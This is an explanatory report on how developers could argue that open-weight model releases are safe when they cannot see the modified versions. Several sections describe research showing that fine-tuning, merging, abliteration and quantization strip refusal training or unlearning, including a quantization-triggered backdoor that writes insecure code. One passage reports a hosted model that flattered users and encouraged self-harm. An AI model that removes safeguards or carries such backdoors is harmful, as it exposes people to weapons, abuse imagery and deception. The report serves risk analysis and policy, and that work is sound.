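# Safety arguments for open-weight AI releases when the developer cannot see the modified versions

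## What an open-weight release gives up, and what a safety argument must claim

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many other commercial models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Developers of both kinds test for dangerous abilities and train their models to decline harmful requests. But when a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people will use them to build further models, most of which the developer will never see.

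### Weights, and how one model becomes another

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, often billions of them. The model turns text into numbers, runs these through a long series of calculations with the weights, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve these predictions. Whatever the model learns, useful or dangerous, is stored in the weights.

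Running a model takes slightly more than the weights. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into numbered fragments), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Open source requires much more. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Llama has a restrictive licence and its training code is not published, so people who care about the term usually don't count it as open source. For safety, the missing data probably matters more than the licence, because a licence doesn't stop the model from running, but without the data outsiders can't check what hazardous material went into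 training.

Anyone with the weights can make a new model from them, and four methods account for much of what happens in practice.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It can adjust every weight, or it can leave the originals alone and train a small set of add-on weights, a popular shortcut called LoRA. Merging combines models without any training. If two models share an architecture, their weights line up position by position, and a few lines of code can average them in any proportion. Quantization rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which is roughly the difference between needing a server and needing a good desktop computer. Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the answers of the first, the teacher. The student can be smaller and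 have a different architecture, and none of its weights need come from the teacher. Since distillation needs only outputs, it works on closed models too.

Each method produces a model that nobody has yet tested, and its behaviour can shift unintentionally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation among the changes that can impair a model's safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites evidence that users can accidentally weaken safety training while fine-tuning for something else.

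### What the developer controls, before and after

With a hosted model, users can reach the weights only through the developer's systems. The developer can ask customers who they are when they open an account, block prompts with a filter, and check answers with a second filter before customers see them. It can also keep logs, search them for signs of abuse, and close accounts that break its rules. If the model has a fault, the developer can patch the model for everybody at once or take it down.

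Very little of this remains after an open-weight release. A filter is a separate program, and someone running the model on their own machine can leave it switched off. The developer has no accounts to close and no logs to read. It can publish a patched version, but users of the old one may not download it. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that the developer also loses the ability to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

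Some obstacles to misuse remain after release. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar point about filters that developers ship with the weights, which are trivial to disable but still help against accidents and unsophisticated users.

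Closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning if the provider sells it as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this point, citing an attack that worked on both Llama 2 and the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. A hosted model with a fine-tuning service therefore needs some of the same scrutiny as an open-weight model, but the two situations aren't equal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a similar attack on a hosted model and concludes that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. A provider that notices an abusive fine-tuning job on its own service can cancel it and delete the result.

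### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The practice began formally in Britain and, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), has spread to fields such as cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case has four parts, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists under slightly different names: a claim about an outcome ("the system is safe enough"), evidence, an argument for why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and the context in which the argument holds. A claim about process, such as "We tested the model with the best available methods", is a common substitute for a claim about an outcome, but it isn't enough because it could be true of a dangerous model.

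Suppose a company offers a chat model through its own website, and the worry is that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A very short safety case might claim that the service doesn't give an amateur serious help towards such a weapon. The context is that customers can reach the model only through registered accounts on the company's site, where the filters are running, and that the company keeps the weights private. The argument is that the model has some of the relevant knowledge, but refusal training, the filters, and staff who spot and ban abusers keep customers from getting it. The evidence is a set of trials in which hired attackers tried to get past all three barriers and failed or got caught.

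*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this sort of argument a control safety case. The alternative is an inability safety case, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, so no barriers are necessary.

Once the company publishes the weights, the safety argument's context becomes anyone making any change to the model, which weakens the rest of the argument. Two of the three barriers were parts of the company's service and don't protect a downloaded copy. The third, refusal training, is built into the weights, but anyone who has them can train it away. The attackers' trials tested the model together with filters and staff that the new users don't have, so they provide very little evidence about those users. The claim itself covered only the company's service, but the danger now comes from a large collection of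 models, most of which don't exist yet.

The company could limit the safety case to a narrower context, such as "the unmodified model, used under its licence". The case might then be sound, but it would leave out nearly everything that people worry about when a capable model's weights go public.

### The bounding claim

What would a claim about the whole collection look like? Let W be the released weights. Let B be a modification budget: the compute, data, skill and time that somebody has for changing them. D(W, B) is the set of all models that this person could make starting from W without spending more than B. It includes W itself, since spending nothing is an option. Let c(W′) be the dangerous capability of a model W′, for example its score on a test of weapons-related biology, and let T be the capability threshold, the level at which the developer's own policy demands stronger safeguards.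 The bounding claim is then:

max { c(W′) : W′ ∈ D(W, B) } ≤ T

In words, the most dangerous model that anyone can make from this one, on this budget, stays at or below the threshold.

The budget does a lot of work here. Without it the claim would be false of almost any model, because someone with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch and never touch W. A bounding claim is informative only when B is well below the cost of getting the same capability some other way. (What people can already do without the new release is the subject of marginal risk, a separate argument with its own history.)

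The relevant budget B is that of the best-equipped party willing to share its modified model. Basing B on a typical misuser, perhaps one person with a rented graphics card, would set it too low, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper describes four tiers of actor: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups whose means are comparable to the model developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without any skill. In the notation above, once a team with budget B has published some W′, everyone else starts from W′ instead of W.

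D also grows after release, even if B stays fixed, because more models to merge with and more datasets to fine-tune on become available every month. So a claim that is true on release day can be false a year later, even if no one made an error.

A model's capability score c also depends on how hard the tester tries. The Google DeepMind paper cites a case in which giving models tools and letting them reason step by step, among other techniques, raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Strictly, c(W′) should be the score under the best prompting and tools that the budget allows, which puts a second maximum inside the first. The paper acknowledges that there is always another way to improve a score, and leaves open how much effort is enough.

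### Why testing gives the wrong kind of bound

Suppose the developer makes ten modified versions of the model, each as dangerous as the developer can make it, and measures them all. These ten models belong to D(W, B), so their highest score can't exceed the maximum over the whole set, but it may be well below it. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the maximum, while the safety claim is that the maximum is no higher than T. One score over T refutes the claim, but even a thousand scores under T don't prove it.

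Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show how large the shortfall can be. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The knowledge they targeted was hazardous biology. They then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering with the model's internals. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge correctly. After unlearning with the method that scored best overall, it answered 26% correctly, which is close to guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%.

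So tampering tests are much better than prompt tests for this purpose, but they still give only lower bounds. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds", citing the experiment just described. But Che and colleagues found only that fine-tuning attacks give a conservative estimate of how well *prompt* attacks will do, including prompt attacks the tester hasn't tried. That is useful to the developer of a hosted model, whose users mostly have only prompts. It puts no upper bound on what a different fine-tuning run, or a merge with a model released later, might achieve.

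Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of modifications computationally prohibitive, since even one standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, algorithm and, above all, data. They also note that safeguards which withstand some kinds of tampering fail against others. This weakens Che and colleagues' analogy with buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load. A floor that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five, but modifications can't be ranked this way. A model that withstands a long fine-tuning run may still fail after being merged with another model.

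A developer can search harder for dangerous modifications than any plausible attacker would, and argue that if its own specialists fell far short of T, outsiders with less money and worse data probably will too. This is the reasoning behind malicious fine-tuning, the test reported in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), in which the company trained its own model to be more capable of harm before release. The argument is inductive, and its strength depends on how far the best result fell below T, how much the developer spent, and how many different kinds of change it tried, all of which a reader can check.

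### "It can't" and "it won't let you"

A developer can try to support a bounding claim in two ways. One is to argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even after modification, because it lacks the knowledge or skill and budget B is too small to add it. The other is to accept that the model has, or may have, the ability, and argue that nobody with budget B can remove the safeguards.

The claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task and the claim that its safeguards will hold need different evidence. To support the first, a developer has to disable the safeguards, train the model further on the dangerous task, and measure how well it performs. Refusal rates are irrelevant to this claim. To support the second, the developer has to attack the safeguards and report how much effort it takes to remove them. A score on a dangerous-capability test taken with refusal training still in place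 supports neither claim, since a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to answer.

They also fail differently. A model that lacks a skill tends to need new data and a lot of training to acquire it, so its capability should rise gradually as the budget grows. Safeguards laid over an existing skill can fail all at once, and published attacks have removed them with little computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work that undid the safety training of Llama 2's 70-billion-weight chat model for under $200 of computing. Che and colleagues reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers lasted several hundred steps, and that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A claim that safeguards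 will hold can be true for a very small B, but a developer who makes it should say how small.

That leaves open-weight developers with a problem that grows as models improve. According to the Google DeepMind paper, inability arguments stop working once a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer of a hosted model can then turn to filters, monitoring and restricted access, but a developer that wants to publish weights must either rely on safeguards inside the model, with the record just described, or hold the weights back. In August 2026, Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, temporarily held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.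 Staged release gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to catch and fix problems before the weights come out, but it does not reduce D(W, B) on the day they do.

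## What people did with released models: Hugging Face derivatives and Stable Diffusion

D(W, B), the set of models that somebody could make from released weights, is too large to examine. But people have made and uploaded some of these models, mostly to Hugging Face, and researchers can count those.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), which the company published on 30 November. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg counted 1.86 million in mid-2025 in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Each "model" in these counts is a repository, a folder of files uploaded by one account, so the same weights in three formats can count three times. Few of the three million are major original models.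 *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the main open language models, covers about 1,500.

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has the most derivatives of any family. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, in a passage quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a press statement the same month. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025, 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, while more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag, a looser connection. Alibaba's figure may be higher because it counted tagged repositories, or models on other sites.

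On Hugging Face's stricter count, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. The total passed 170,000 by the end of November, as expected at that rate. Running a one-hour safety test on each new derivative would take eight or nine machines working day and night, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford. So the number of public derivatives isn't a good excuse for not testing any of them. Derivatives that nobody uploads, or that people upload without saying where they came from, are a harder problem.

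People also no longer make all the uploads themselves. 凤凰网 reports that software that identified itself as belonging to an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. Repositories include datasets and small applications as well as models.

### How deep the chains run, and what gets lost

Laufer and his co-authors built family trees of models, using the tags that uploaders fill in to link each model to its parent. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models across five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes, so a developer that checked only direct children would miss most of this family.

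*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that 7% went to models at least two modifications away from their starting point. That share is small, but it is still a lot of copies because Hugging Face's most popular models have millions of downloads a month.

Derivatives tend to have less documentation than the models they were made from. The main document is the model card, where the uploader describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no card. Where parent and child both had one, the parent's was on average about twice as long. Around 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that a training tool wrote at least part of the card. Such a tool can fill in the learning rate, but it has no information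 about whether the model still refuses to help with a bomb.

In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child model had a different licence from its parent, usually one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms as well. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would also explain many of the changes, since uploaders pick the licence from a menu. Either way, someone who finds a grandchild model may not see the use restrictions in the original licence.

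All these figures depend on uploaders recording the parent model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen argue in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) that most model metadata does not accurately record heritage, and present a method that reconstructs family trees from the weights alone. The method works because a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble its parent's. It would not help with distilled models, which may share no weights with their teacher.

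### Models that people altered so that they stop refusing

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They link to Hugging Face searches for the labels "uncensored" and "abliterated"; the second means that the refusal behaviour was edited out of the weights directly. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counts 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models. That is well under 1% of what Hugging Face hosted at the time.

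Sokhansanj also tested whether the labels were accurate. He put unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 modified models and to unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Size made little difference, and some 14-billion-weight variants complied as often as 70-billion-weight ones. The top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so a host could reach most of the traffic by dealing with a few accounts, though their owners could open new ones.

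A count based on labels includes only people who advertise their modifications. It misses those who removed refusals quietly or weakened them without noticing.

### What ordinary changes do to safety

Fine-tuning is the best-studied cause of accidental damage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after training them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They wrote a test of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and reported the share of answers that got a 5.

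| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 18.8% |

Nobody in this experiment was trying to make a harmful model, but the Llama model went from almost never giving the most harmful kind of answer to giving it one time in six. Deliberate training had a much larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised the rate of such answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

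Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why training on recipes and summaries affects refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training and found that the two differ mostly in the first few words of their answers. Safety training had largely taught the models to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. Fine-tuning also changes the opening words more than later ones, so it erodes the part of the answer that safety training had changed most.

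Some harmless datasets weaken a model's refusals more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, searched ordinary instruction data for the examples most likely to have this effect. After training on 100 of these, a model complied with more than 70% of the harmful requests they tried, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen data. The 100 examples looked innocent, and many were lists or maths questions, so a downstream modifier who checked the training data for anything suspicious would find nothing.

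People who fine-tune a model can make it safer with little extra data, if they know they need to. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that making 3% of the training examples safety demonstrations, a few hundred in all, substantially improved a fine-tuned model's safety. The upstream developer can't add these examples for the modifier and can only recommend them in a model card, which the modifier may not read.

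Merging models can undo safety training, and the standard methods do nothing to protect it. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) used several popular methods to merge safety-trained models with specialist models that had weaker safety training. The merged models inherited the specialists' skills and their willingness to answer harmful requests. When the researchers included safety examples in the data that guided the merge, the merged model kept both the skills and the refusals.

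Arithmetic on weights can also restore safety. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, took models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as coding, maths and following instructions in Hindi. They calculated a "safety vector", roughly the difference in weights between a safe model and a deliberately unsafe copy, and added it to these models. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% where the fine-tuning had trained only a small set of weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% where it had trained all of them. The models kept most of their skill at the tasks. Subtracting the vector would remove safety, so the method helps only when the people modifying a model want to keep it safe.

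Quantization seems the most innocent of these changes because it adds no data and no new purpose, and it is usually fairly harmless. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) tested three leading language models, compressed with five methods, on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity and privacy. Models at 4 bits per weight behaved much like the originals, but at 3 bits trustworthiness fell significantly.

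Quantization can undo a safety property that depends on small differences in the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had gone through unlearning. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, but after quantization to 4 bits they retained 83%. This happens because unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability change each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase a slight change. Suppose that 4-bit storage allows sixteen values, spaced 0.1 apart, and that unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both round to 0.3, so the quantized weight is the same as it would be without unlearning.

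The knowledge in that experiment came from news articles and books and was not dangerous. A developer could guard against the effect by also testing the quantized versions, which would take little extra work because only a few formats are popular. This testing would also help against deliberate attacks. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it, for example by writing insecure code. A host that scanned only the uploaded file would find nothing wrong.

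### Stable Diffusion: the release

The language-model experiments measure what modified models will do when asked, but the harm itself is documented in the case of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it with computing power from Stability AI, a London start-up that released the weights publicly on 22 August 2022.

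Stability AI's safety argument relied mainly on a licence and a safety classifier. The licence forbade illegal and harmful uses and required anyone who distributed a derivative to pass on those restrictions. The classifier came with the software and blocked unwanted images by default, though the company said in its announcement that users could adjust it. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, told The Verge in September 2022 that people were responsible for using the technology ethically and legally, and that he expected bad uses to be a very small percentage. This was less cautious than the model card, which said that the training data included adult material and that the model wasn't fit for use in products without additional safety measures.

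None of the company's claims covered modified models, which it was encouraging people to make. The classifier was also weak. Stability AI hadn't documented what it did, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that it checked for sexual content and ignored violence and gore.

Methods for customising image models appeared at about the same time. On 2 August, three weeks before the release, Gal and colleagues published Textual Inversion, which taught an image generator a new object or style from three to five pictures. Three days after the release, Google researchers published DreamBooth, which did the same for a specific subject, such as a particular dog, with much better likeness. Within weeks, hobbyists had DreamBooth working on Stable Diffusion. Mostaque put the cost of training the original model at about $600,000. Hawkins, Russell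 and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that a variant that reproduces a particular person's appearance can be made from as few as 20 images in as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

### What investigators found

For its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery online and gets it taken down, examined one dark-web forum over one month. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. The IWF assessed the 11,108 it thought most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. Some showed real victims of past abuse in new scenes. The IWF also pointed out that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote, citing the IWF and others, that modified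 open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making such material.

Hawkins and his co-authors searched the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image-model variants, for ones that imitate identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and many of the descriptions signalled an intent to make intimate images. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with under 10,000 followers. The count includes variants of Flux, a later family of image models, as well as variants of Stable Diffusion.

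The training data for the original Stable Diffusion model came from LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported 3,226 entries in the list that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline. Thiel didn't think that these images alone explained the model's ability to generate such material, because a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity separately can combine the two.

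### What the developer, the hosts and lawmakers did

For its next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered most adult images out of the training data. Mostaque explained to users on Discord that an open model can't contain both children and sexual content. Many users were angry, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Anyone who preferred the older models could keep using them.

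Stability AI didn't fully control the older line either. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 from its own account. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. Version 1.5 became one of the most popular bases for derivatives, and in 2023 Thiel recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on it that lacked safety measures. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation, but copies that other accounts had already uploaded stayed available.

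Civitai did not ban models of real people until May 2025, partly because the companies that processed its card payments pressured it to. Two months later, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 such models, which users had moved from Civitai. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but derivatives can easily remain available after one host removes them.

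Lawmakers have targeted images and specialised tools more than general models. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or distributing an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse material. This offence would cover a Stable Diffusion variant made for that purpose, but not the original model, which its makers designed for general use.

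### What a test before release could have shown

A test of the unmodified model with the classifier switched off would have shown that it could produce sexual images, which the model card more or less admitted. Testing whether it could produce child sexual abuse imagery was much harder, because making such an image is a crime in Britain and many other countries, even for safety testers. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers run such tests. In 2022, Stability AI could legally have tested the model's ability to draw children and its ability to draw nudity separately, and strong results on both should have been a warning.

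The developer could also have checked the training data. Thiel found suspect entries partly by comparing images with databases of known abuse material, and the tools for that had existed for over a decade. This was probably the most valuable check available, since it could have led to a different model. After a bad test result on a finished model, the developer can only decide whether to release it.

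Testing derivatives before release would have been of limited use. Textual Inversion was already public, so the company could have used it to customise its own model on pictures of a consenting employee. That would have shown that a modifier could produce a likeness of anyone at little cost. But the company would have underestimated the quality of the likenesses, because DreamBooth came out three days after the release. It would also have underestimated how many people would make them, because the easy tools and the sharing sites came later still. No test on the weights could have predicted 35,000 variants, because that number depended on how many people wanted them.

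The bounding claim also fits awkwardly here. A threshold T works reasonably well for a rare and dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, where the developer needs to know whether any derivative has it. But in 2022 a patient person with photo-editing software could already make one fake intimate picture of a neighbour. Stable Diffusion's derivatives made this quick and cheap, and possible for people with no skill, so a developer would have needed a claim about how many people would do it.

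### What the counts cannot show

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model. Most models on Hugging Face are available without an account, according to the French Clubic article *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, so the site often can't tell who took a copy. An automated system that downloads a model again every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a person who downloads it once and shares it with a hundred friends adds one.

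No count includes private derivatives. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records has good reasons not to upload the result, as does a criminal who modifies a model. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many private derivatives exist. Public derivatives may not be representative of them, because people who upload a model generally want others to see it.

The evidence also rarely links a particular model to the harm it caused. Hawkins and his co-authors know how often people downloaded deepfake variants, but not how many pictures they made or whom they sent them to. The IWF knows how many illegal images its analysts found, but an image seldom shows which variant produced it. Download counts don't measure harm, since one person can make thousands of images with one model, and the users of a variant with thousands of downloads may never have shared what they made. It's also unknown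 how many of the images on that forum their makers would have produced some other way if Stability AI had not released the weights.

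## The marginal-risk framework of 2024 and how governments used it

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. For that forum, it depends on how many of the images people would have made anyway. Absolute risk is the total danger from a model, whatever else is available.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a method for assessing open-weight models. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities, and a few worked at organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The method has six steps, adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

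### The six steps, applied to fake intimate images

The analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. For fake intimate images, Kapoor and colleagues name people who alter pictures of public figures or people they know, either individually or in groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram. This step matters because a lone amateur and a government agency would use a model very differently.

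The analyst then describes the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models. In this case there was already plenty. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and by 2020 a Telegram bot running older AI methods had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The next step is to describe existing defences. Nobody could do much about the software, which ran on ordinary computers, but platforms could remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated removals across several of them.

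The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found it in the variants fine-tuned to depict specific people. Unskilled users found these far easier to use than Photoshop, and the developer of a closed image model could have guarded against them. There were also documented victims. Nearly all of this added risk came from derivatives, so an analyst who looked only at the model as released would have missed most of it.

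In the fifth step, the analyst assesses how easily society can adapt to defend against the new risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping the spread of image models was generally not feasible because they were small enough to run on a phone, but that cracking down on variants made for this purpose was feasible. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. The main ones here were that offenders could move to encrypted or anonymous services, and that models already released would remain in use even if later ones had robust safeguards.

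Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for fake intimate images but low marginal risk for automatically finding security flaws in software. Attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. The second conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on more capable models not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but an analyst would have to check them again for every new generation of models.

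### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it had addressed each step of the framework fully, partly or not at all.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
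| Cyberattacks using malware | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Fake intimate images | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

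The only complete study was a 2023 paper by Thiel and colleagues on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They measured a baseline (less than 1% of the material on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated) and showed that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models. The biological weapons study, by Gopal and colleagues, was much less complete. It described how somebody without training might obtain a pandemic virus with a model's help, but didn't compare this with what the same person could find on the internet.

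Kapoor and colleagues wrote that a study with gaps wasn't necessarily wrong, but was insufficient on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. A low score doesn't show that the risk is small, either. The scores matter to policy only once somebody decides who has the burden of proof. If critics have to show added harm before a government restricts a release, four of the seven studies gave them no usable evidence. The same gaps count against developers if they have to show that a release adds little harm.

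The researchers also noted that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and covers only risks that people have already thought of.

### How NTIA used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology had all submitted comments asking the agency to use the marginal-risk framework.

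In its *Background* chapter, NTIA set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk had to be greater when a model's weights were public than when they were private. It had to be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models below the order's threshold of 10 billion parameters. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from what people had already published, though this condition mattered mainly for proposals to restrict weights.

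The second condition excluded most of the models behind the misuse with the best evidence of marginal risk. That misuse is the making of fake intimate pictures and child sexual abuse material, and the image models people use for it have well under 10 billion parameters. NTIA discussed these images anyway, and pointed out that restrictions on large models wouldn't stop them.

NTIA found little evidence about the risks of large models. In its *Public Safety* chapter, it wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could already get from the internet. It added that future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or they became much better at multi-step reasoning. It thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear, and that the largest near-term effect might be on phishing.

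NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It recommended monitoring. The agency wrote that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. A ban would hold back research, including safety research, and could drive investment and talent to other countries, whose developers could publish weights anyway. It would also stop the government from gathering the evidence it lacked about what open models actually did.

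Under NTIA's approach to monitoring, officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare responses for when a sign passed its threshold. They would also test closed models, because closed models' current capabilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later.

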